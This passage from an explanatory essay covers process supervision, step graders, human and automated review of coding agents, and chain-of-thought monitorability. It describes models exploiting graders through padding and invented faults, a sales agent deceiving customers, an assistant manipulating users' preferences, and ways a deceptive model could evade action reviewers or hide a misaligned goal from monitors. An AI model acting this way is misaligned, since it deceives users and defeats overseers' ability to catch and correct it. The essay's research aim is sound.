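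Labeling also added to the cost of development. If we assume, for illustration, that each label takes 30 seconds and labelers earn $30 an hour, 800,000 labels take about 6,700 hours and cost $200,000. That is a small amount for a large AI company, but labeling would cost much more if only a specialist could judge a step and needed an hour to do it.

The reward models in the main comparison also trained on different data. The answer-trained model saw about ten times as many solutions, and the step labels went mostly to wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model trained on identical solutions, and step labels still gave clearly better results. But human labels would have been too expensive for this experiment, so the large reward model supplied them.

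These results have since been surpassed. The 500 test problems became a standard benchmark, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, whose reward ignored the steps, solved 95.9% of them in a single attempt. This shows that a developer could reach very high accuracy without step labels. It doesn't settle which kind of supervision is better, because R1-Zero's base model was much stronger than GPT-4, and another model built on that base already scored 90.2%.

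### Why DeepSeek gave up step graders

DeepSeek's researchers tried step-level reward models while developing R1 and abandoned them. In its discussion of failed attempts, *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be too poor, and labels from people don't scale.
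- A model in training learns to exploit the grader. Retraining the grader to keep up takes more computation and makes the whole process more complicated.

This is consistent with Lightman and colleagues' results. DeepSeek's researchers also found that step graders were good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, which is how OpenAI used them. But when the grader's scores became the reward in large-scale training, the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. Training on those scores lets the model learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, which can't happen when the grader only ranks solutions. The researchers describe their experience without giving measurements of the benefit or the computation, and they say their failures don't prove the approach can't work.

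Others had seen the same problem. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that learned to write nonsense or add needless steps when a step grader supplied part of the reward. Adding up the step scores can encourage this padding. If a grader gives each harmless step 0.9, a ten-step solution earns 9, and the same solution padded to 40 steps earns 36. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores instead, so an extra step could never raise the overall score. The 2024 paper tested a limit on what the model could gain from the grader and a second change that kept the total reward bounded. Both reduced the exploitation, but neither makes the grader's judgements of individual steps more accurate.

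### Rewarding proofs that a verifier accepts

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek went back to a learned grader for mathematical proofs, because many proof problems have no final answer to compare with a key. Models trained on final answers also often wrote invalid proofs and then called them valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read a problem and a proof, list any faults, and score the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

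Mathematical experts first scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward was one minus the distance between its score and theirs. The verifier could therefore earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. To prevent this, the experts also scored the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a second grader, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults exist and justify the score. After the meta-verifier's verdict was added to the reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed equally accurate. Because the meta-verifier also measured that improvement, some of it could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

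The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. The total reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the honesty and accuracy of the assessment. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. If the proof has a fatal flaw, the model earns 0.24 for describing the flaw correctly and nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. As in confession training, the model gains by admitting a failure, but always less than it would by succeeding.

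This design avoids some of the problems that led DeepSeek to drop step graders and handles the rest with extra work. Nobody has to define a step, because the verifier scores the whole proof. Experts provide the initial labels. To stay ahead of exploitation, Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier on new proofs in every round, which had seemed too demanding for R1.

Human labelling became the bottleneck as the proofs got harder and their errors subtler. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported fault several times. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no faults. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced all human labelling, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts'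 judgements in quality checks.

Experts graded the final results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses before any revision, and then went through up to 16 rounds of revision.

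The accuracy lost to this method can't be calculated, because these proofs have no answer key on which a competing model could have been trained. The design restores only some of the properties that amplification and debate required. The judge is no weaker than the model it judges, since training of the proof writer starts from the verifier's weights and the finished model does both jobs. In the prover-verifier experiments on grade-school mathematics, a verifier as large as the prover failed to keep solutions readable. DeepSeek's experts could evidently follow the proofs well enough to mark them, although Shao and colleagues didn't measure how easy that was. The verifier also sees only the problem and the proof, so the reward doesn't cover any reasoning that came before the proof.

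### Step labels without people

Most recent work on step grading tries to avoid human labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one common substitute. A model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75.

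This measures whether a step leads to the right answer, which a wrong step can also do. For example, a model continuing from Tyrion's "2 days in a day" would probably multiply six by two and get the right answer, 12, nearly every time. The false statement would therefore score close to 1, even though a human grader would reject it.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no separate step labels. A model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step as right or wrong and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Its reward depends only on that prediction. Since careful step checks make the prediction more accurate, training also tends to improve them, much as Uesato and colleagues' reward model had come to agree with human step labels. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 3,200 labelled solutions, scored 85.2 on ProcessBench,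 a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. It scored higher than Claude-4.7-Opus and GPT-5.4-Instruct, neither of which had special training for the test, and slightly lower than o1-mini. If its step checks prove as useful in other work, this method removes most of the labelling cost that made process supervision expensive.

The grader is still a learned model, so the risk of exploitation remains. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking each step with a program instead. The model builds its solution from operations that declare the kinds of input they take and output they produce, and a program checks that every step matches those declarations. This check needs no labels, and confident prose doesn't affect its result. But it covers only the kinds of input and output. In a hypothetical tram estimate, it could confirm that a step returned a price in dollars,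 but not that the price was for the right kind of rail.

Developers can also keep the answer key as a safeguard. The survey describes a method called Posterior GRPO, which rewards a programming model for good reasoning only if the final program is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise adds step-level feedback to answer-based training and aims to keep the reliability of the answer check. Both methods need known answers, so they suit tasks where a developer could already use RLVR.

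### When checking steps improves accuracy

Checking steps most clearly helps when the steps themselves are the desired output, because low trace error is then a form of accuracy. For example, a proof with a gap doesn't establish its conclusion, and a student who is given the right answer with a false explanation learns something false.

Checking the steps can also help when only the answer matters, if the problems are hard. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. If only the answers are graded, the model learns from each of the 99 failures only that something went wrong. If a grader finds that the first 14 steps of a failed attempt were sound and the fifteenth was not, the model learns much more from that attempt. Lightman and colleagues believe this explains their result.

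However, a grader that reads steps needs text divided into steps. Requiring a fixed format can lower accuracy, as it did when Google DeepMind's solver had to write short numbered steps for its judge. Human graders may also reject good steps that they don't understand. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout, where a program can measure power use and area, but approving each design decision would require detailed expert knowledge. DeepSeek's researchers left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained partly because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep it from finding better ones.

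It is still unclear whether step rewards justify the extra computation they require. A fair test would give training with step rewards and training on answers alone the same total computation, including what the grader uses. If grading doubles the computation per training example, the model trained on answers alone should get twice as many examples. The small experiment by Lightman and colleagues used the same solutions for both methods but did not equalize the labelling effort, and it did not train a solver. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares step, answer and mixed rewards in small models, and warns that step rewards can make training less stable and produce needlessly long reasoning unless something constrains the solution as a whole.

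### Whose judgement the grader learns

Amplification lets a model stand in for a person if it has learned to make that person's decisions. By that standard, the step graders of Uesato and Lightman keep the human check, because they learned from people's verdicts on individual steps. A grader that scores steps by how often they lead to the known answer does not keep that check. DeepSeek's verifier is in between, since it was trained first on experts' scores and finally on labels produced by models.

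In mathematics the distinction rarely matters, because a step that people would reject usually makes the answer wrong too. It matters more for agents, because people might forbid some of the most effective steps. Suppose an agent sells insurance and can close a sale by misdescribing the policy. A grader that estimates each step's value from eventual sales will give the false description a high score. A person who read the step, or a model trained on people's judgments of steps, would give it a low one. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes, it is often unclear whether an agent's individual action is correct, so developers have started estimating this from eventual outcomes. An agent trained this way gets feedback at every step but still has the incentives of outcome supervision.

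Uesato and colleagues make a related argument about tampering, in which a system corrupts the feedback it receives. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could increase its reward by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action before seeing its effects, the assistant gets no reward for their later satisfaction. This protection disappears if people base their ratings on the outcomes they predict.

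Keeping people's judgement in the grader is hardest for work they can't understand. Uesato and colleagues accept that process supervision can compete in general only if people come to understand more of what the systems do, and they suggest amplification and debate could help.

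## Human review of work done by AI agents

Developers collect human labels on reasoning steps once, for training. When AI agents write software or run experiments, people can also check the work itself, which takes time on every task. As agents get faster, checking can grow from a small share of the total time to most of it.

Software developers have the most experience with this. They check agents' work in three main ways:

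- Approval of single actions: the agent stops and asks before it runs a command or changes a file.
- Review of finished code: the agent's work goes into a pull request, a set of proposed changes that another developer can read before they join the shared code.
- Audits of a sample: someone picks a few pieces of work and examines them closely.

### Approving one action at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every command or file change. OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands, and asks before doing anything outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted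 a user. At 15 seconds per request, reviewing them would take three hours. The agent may lose more time than that waiting for answers, because if it works overnight, it stops at its first request until someone returns.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are routine, and a careful reader would approve most of them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automated replacement for the user approves about 99% of requests.

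To test whether people stop dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more.

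Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made the classifier the default for most of its plans. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so developers protecting their own data might do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful.

Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check at all.

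Anthropic also reports that business customers who use the classifier instead of manual approval complete about 25% more pull requests. If the classifier caused the whole difference, manual approval would cut output by about a fifth. But more productive developers may be more likely to choose the classifier.

### Whether a habitual approval is oversight

In amplification, the human expert has to read each reply to write the next subquestion, but a person can approve a permission request without reading it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls approval of AI-written work without comprehension "meaningless".

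Human approval gave some protection in Anthropic's experiment, where people stopped about one dangerous command in seven. An approval also records who accepted the action. But a company that counted every approved action as one a person had checked would greatly overestimate its protection. The approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions people miss, so the company would have to plant known dangers and count how many its reviewers catch.

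Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may help. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole job, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than safety, but they show that users are reading the plans. Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, though this approval won't catch an agent that later departs from the plan.

Experienced users also seem to replace approval with supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. This saves time and can work well when mistakes are reversible, but it protects poorly against an action that leaks a password or deletes a database before anyone notices.

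### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on reviewing finished work comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged (added to the shared code) within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The output figures below compare early 2025 with April 2026, and the review figures show the change over the study period.

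| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues attribute a smaller gain, about 1.5 times, to each developer's own use of AI, because some of the increase happened across the whole company. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

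The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Applying the percentages in the table to the growth in volume suggests that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that reached the shared code with no human review rose about ninefold.

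An approval without comment is hard to interpret because the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have approved the work out of habit. He et al. could not measure how carefully reviewers read.

Review also became slower. After the mandate, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Before volume surged, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received human comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across the company fell in 2026 mainly because more work bypassed this kind of review.

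He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly despite the loss of human review. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Much of the lost human review may have rarely caught serious mistakes, or automated review may have caught them instead. These measures may also miss the damage, because developers can't reverse a change for a security flaw that nobody has found, and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble.

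*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that developers on open-source projects merged agents' pull requests faster, on average, than people's, perhaps because the changes were narrower. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Some of the faster merging may therefore come from skipping review.

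### More code, but not as many releases

Human review could explain why AI has increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Using all three generations of AI coding tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, but releases by only 30%.

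Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages, from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, and they estimate that extra output from one stage is a poor substitute for effort at the next. By their estimates, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59% if nothing else changed, and would raise releases, five stages after code, by about 9%. Agents have done better than that because they also help with some of the later stages.

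However, the study doesn't isolate the cost of review, because human effort in the model also includes coordination and design decisions. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT Sloan, Eastwood notes that developers still have to test and polish a product and find out what users want. AI tools may also write more lines than a job needs. The gap between commits and releases shows that later stages hold work back, but abolishing code review might close little of that gap.

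### What full review does to a speed-up

Suppose a task takes four hours, one of which is review by a colleague. An agent does the other three hours of work ten times faster, in 18 minutes, but the review still takes an hour. The whole task now takes 78 minutes, about 3.1 times faster than before. The table shows what happens if the company reviews only a random sample of tasks.

| Share of tasks reviewed | Average time per task | Speed-up | Share of bad tasks examined, on average |
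|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78 minutes | 3.1 times | 100% |
| Half | 48 minutes | 5 times | 50% |
| One in ten | 24 minutes | 10 times | 10% |
| None | 18 minutes | 13.3 times | 0% |

Reviewing one task in ten keeps most of the agents' speed but leaves about nine in ten bad tasks unexamined. Reviewers also miss some of the faults in the tasks they do check. Full review slows the work more when agents run in parallel, because a reviewer who spends an hour on each task can check only eight in a working day, whether the agents finish ten or a thousand.

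Random sampling is much better at catching mistakes that recur than mistakes that happen once. If an agent makes the same mistake in 20 tasks, a reviewer who checks a random 10% of tasks has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. If the agent makes a disastrous mistake only once, the reviewer has a 10% chance of seeing it. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find recurring mistakes, but a poor way to stop a single irreversible action.

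A company can improve on random selection by sending the riskiest work to people. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* follows a similar rule, letting the classifier check all his own coding but reading each item himself when the work affects other teams. This saves reviewers time without leaving the most consequential mistakes to chance, provided someone can recognise risky work before reviewing it.

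### Auditing the people who approved the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a sampled audit that tests whether anyone understands the work. Independent auditors would choose an important contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. The contribution might include the results of hundreds of agent runs. The people responsible would then have to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

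The group would need to thoroughly understand the design, the process and how the implementation behaves, and to know the results well. No one member would have to know everything, as long as the group did. They would not have to explain a model's internal workings beyond what the industry already understands. If they failed to meet this standard, they would have to pause that work, and any release that depended on it, until they fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release.

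The benefit of audits could extend beyond the few contributions that auditors examine, because people who know they may have to explain a piece of work have a reason to read it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked an automated system more carefully. It is uncertain whether this would hold for staff directing hundreds of agents, and preparing for audits would take up their time. If every contributor has to understand every contribution in case it is audited, a small number of audits could slow down almost all the work.

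Such audits also do not directly change agents' incentives, only the chance that a person notices when an agent cuts corners. An agent whose training rewards only finished tasks has the same reason to cut corners as before.

### Using another model as the reviewer

AI can also help people review code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. The reviewer comments on possible bugs, and it can search the whole codebase and run code. OpenAI uses it on every internal pull request, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external ones a day.

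OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore or turn off a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues want comments for which this value is as high as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves 20 minutes on average. At 20%, it wastes a minute, so it isn't worth making. A serious security flaw would justify a comment at much lower odds, but only if the reviewer recognises how serious it might be. Someone trying to hide a flaw would make it look unlikely and unimportant. The setting that makes the tool pleasant to use could therefore be wrong for catching deliberate sabotage. OpenAI lets users adjust this setting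 and uses more sensitive checks in training, where false alarms don't take up a developer's time.

When the reviewer comments on a pull request, developers change the code in response 52.7% of the time. For code written entirely by Codex's cloud agent, the figure is 46%. The reviewer can find many known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation it took to write the code. However, its performance falls faster on AI-written code than on human-written code when it has less computation. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it doesn't measure how many bugs both the people and the reviewer missed.

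An AI code reviewer can reduce the effort of oversight or just shift trust to another model, depending on how people use it. A comment that points to a particular line gives a developer something to check, much like a critic's objection in debate. Checking it is usually faster than searching the whole change for a bug, so a human still checks the work but spends less time on it. But if the reviewer makes no comment and the developer merges the code without reading it, the developer is relying entirely on the model. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

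At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer is not a weaker judge and may share the writer's blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for this by comparing how often the reviewer makes useful comments on AI-written and human-written code. So far they see little sign that it has become less effective on its own work. However, fewer useful comments on AI-written code could mean either that the code is better or that the reviewer is missing more problems.

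Automatic approval of actions places more trust in the automated reviewer, because nobody reads most of its decisions. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer rejected seven of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those rejections, so a person had to answer only three requests. In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far to finish its task, such as by weakening security settings. That is much better than Anthropic's testers did, although the two tests used different examples.

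These tests mostly concern accidents and attacks by outsiders. Trębacz and colleagues warn that automatic approval does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. They recommend additional safeguards, including monitoring the model's chain of thought.

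## Keeping the reasoning of reasoning models readable

A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought can catch problems that aren't visible in the finished work, but only if the agent reasons in text that others can follow. RLVR doesn't reward the agent for keeping its reasoning readable.

### Why the reasoning can drift

In RLVR, a model reads a question x, writes reasoning z and gives an answer y. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward on a question is the probability of the right answer:

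π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

The sum includes every chain of thought the model could write, and each one is scored only on how often it leads to the right answer. If clear English and private shorthand lead to the right answer equally often, they get the same reward.

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that a model's output can drift from human language without limit under RLVR, even if the reward never falls. They define this drift as the distance between the two, measured by KL divergence. Drift is limited under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, because those solutions are a fixed distance from human language.

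The proof shows only that drift can happen. To test whether it does, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, using both RLVR and fine-tuning. Other small models then predicted the answer from part of the reasoning, without the question. They followed Llama's and Gemma's reasoning less well after RLVR than after fine-tuning, but for Qwen there was almost no difference.

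Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen had less to learn. Before training, it already gave a right answer to about 61% of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3%, so they had to learn new ways to solve the problems, and their writing changed as they did. Three models are not much evidence, but if models with more to learn generally become harder to read, reasoning will be least readable on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where reviewers need it most.

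Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward, and they conclude that developers may be unable to improve monitorability at the frontier without losing performance. The theorem is weaker than this conclusion because their definition of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. People sometimes give wrong answers, so even a model that wrote perfectly clear English would drift without limit as its accuracy approached 100%. The theorem would therefore hold even if keeping the reasoning readable did not reduce performance.

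Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on tasks people usually get wrong, a model that wrote typical human reasoning and then gave the right answer must be using the words to mean something else. However, a correct argument that people rarely think of can still be easy to read once written down. Sullivan and Koller have not tested this theorem experimentally, so any estimate of the cost of readability has to come from other evidence.

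### Rewarding readable reasoning

DeepSeek's researchers directly rewarded one kind of readability when they trained R1. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese, so they added a reward equal to the share of words in R1's chain of thought that were in the target language. If the target language is English and 950 of 1,000 words are English, the model receives 0.95 on top of its other rewards.

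The researchers tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, the reasoning stayed in one language, the mathematics score was comparable and the coding score fell slightly. *DeepSeek-R1* shows these results in graphs but doesn't state how much the coding score fell. The researchers kept the reward anyway because people preferred the result.

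Counting words requires no labels and almost no computation, but it measures very little, since a string of unrelated English words would get a full score. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning pulls a model's reasoning back towards the language that dominated its pretraining, and that performance drops severely in languages with little training data. Keeping a model's reasoning in one of those languages could therefore be much harder than keeping it in English.

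A more demanding reward depends on whether the reasoning contains enough to reach an answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) had a second model guess the answer from the reasoning alone, then from the reasoning and the question together. If the two guesses matched, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, with rewards based only on the answer, made its reasoning less sufficient on 17 of them. On one puzzle about rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never showed the grid.

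Two changes helped:

- A reward for sufficiency, with the same weight as the reward for the answer, made the reasoning more complete and left accuracy about the same. The extra cost is in training, because the second model has to read each solution twice.
- Fine-tuning on a few worked explanations before RLVR had a larger effect. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight puzzles where the reasoning had been nearly useless. With 64 explanations, the share of sufficient reasoning rose from under 10% to about 65%. Accuracy rose too, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of explanations.

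The second result's apparent negative tax probably comes partly from copying a better solver, because o3-mini, a stronger model, wrote the explanations. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy and would have to pay people to write them. Sufficiency is also a lenient test, because two guesses can match when a step is missing or when both are wrong.

### Whether unreadable reasoning does any work

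Some reasoning is far stranger than reasoning that mixes languages. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage from GPT-5's reasoning, found during an evaluation by the research organisation METR, that includes the complete sentence "Ear illusions." Making a model write normally will reduce its accuracy if it needs such text to think, but removing the text should do no harm if it is noise.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) seemed to show that models need the illegible parts of their reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary of the paper, removing those parts considerably lowered performance.

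The part of that paper about R1 now looks unreliable. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 difficult science questions, but with a different company hosting the model.

| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

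The remaining answers were partly correct. None of the reasoning from the new host was gibberish, so the original host had probably set the model up badly. Jose agreed that this had contaminated his results and that the paper did not properly support some of its claims.

He still defended the removal test as evidence that models get some use out of illegible text. That may be true, but the test doesn't measure a tax, because it shows how the model does with the passage removed, and the tax depends on how it would do with a readable passage instead. On the questions where the original host produced the least legible reasoning, R1 was wrong 78% of the time with that host and 48% of the time with the new one. This comparison is also imperfect, because a faulty setup could damage the answers directly, but it gives no sign that R1 was more accurate when it was harder to read.

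This doesn't settle the question for other models. nostalgebraist thinks the odd style of OpenAI's o3 is a different phenomenon from R1's gibberish. Training settings can also affect legibility. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes models that became highly accurate at mathematics but wrote nonsensical tokens in their reasoning, especially when trained at a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. If a lower temperature produces equally accurate models, a developer could avoid that kind of illegibility with no trade-off.

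### Thinking longer with a smaller model

A chain of thought can be easy to read and still leave out what an overseer needs to know. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) therefore measures how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. It uses 13 evaluations of three types:

- Intervention: the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed.
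- Process: the problem has only a few possible methods of solution, and the monitor has to tell which one the model used.
- Outcome: the researchers can measure a property of the result, such as cheating, and the monitor has to predict it.

OpenAI plots a score called G-mean², usually defined as the share of positive cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything as cheating scores zero, because it clears none of the honest work.

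In late 2025 the results were fairly good. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used another model to grade whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the output. Several frontier models scored highly. The grading needs only a prompt and a capable model, so a developer can repeat it cheaply whenever it changes its training. OpenAI has since released data and code for many of its own tests, which lowers development costs for other companies.

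OpenAI also looked at whether a developer could make a model easier to monitor. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold and gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Among models of equal ability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly.

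OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by switching to the smaller model, and applies it to two comparisons. Compared with the large model reasoning briefly, the small model is about as capable but uses more computation per answer. Compared with the large model given that extra computation, the small model uses no more computation but is slightly less capable. A competitor with the extra computation available would probably use it on the large model, so the loss of ability is more relevant to a developer trying to keep up.

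OpenAI marks multiples of inference compute on a graph but gives no general figure for the tax. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with 100 billion parameters answers a question in 1,000 tokens, and a model with 20 billion needs 8,000 tokens to answer equally well. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the small model uses 1.6 times as much, a tax of 60%. Even if it writes each token four times as fast, it takes twice as long to answer. This delay, which OpenAI did not consider, would matter little for a job that runs overnight but a great deal to a programmer waiting for the answer.

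The evidence comes from one training run per model, and one model in the family didn't fit the trend. The ability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects as the training. A bigger limitation is that the best large models can do some tasks that no small model can do, however long it reasons, so using a small model that reasons longer isn't a way to gain monitorability on those tasks.

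OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions about its answer, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. Giving the monitor the reasoning behind the model's reply improved its predictions, especially when the model had reasoned little before its first answer. The replies alone helped less. These results are preliminary. The method needs extra computation only for the answers someone chooses to inspect, as with a translation written on request.

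### Leaving the reasoning out of grading

The least demanding policy is to let graders see only the model's final output. This requires no labels, second model or additional text. It also avoids penalizing a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, since a model penalized for this may just stop writing about it. OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space in which a model can think without punishment.

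In exchange, the developer gives up direct control over the style and content of the reasoning. It can't penalise rambling or offensive text. A strict version of the policy would also rule out DeepSeek's language reward and the sufficiency reward, because both require scoring the chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a mixed approach in which the helpfulness grader saw only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the harmlessness grader read the reasoning too. Scoring by word count probably does less damage than a harmlessness grader, since it gives the model no reason to leave out any particular thought.

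Developers have found the policy hard to follow. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI built a system to scan its past training for such errors and found some. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI also reran the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, to check for damage. The policy therefore does take development work, because someone has to build the scanner and investigate what it finds.

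OpenAI concluded that the grading had probably done little harm. Redwood Research mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Letting the grader see the reasoning had no measurable effect on the rewards, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant. But these measures could miss a rare effect. Redwood gives a hypothetical example in which a model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only then. This would happen in about 15 of every million attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). In a large enough training run, the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal without visibly changing the overall monitorability score.

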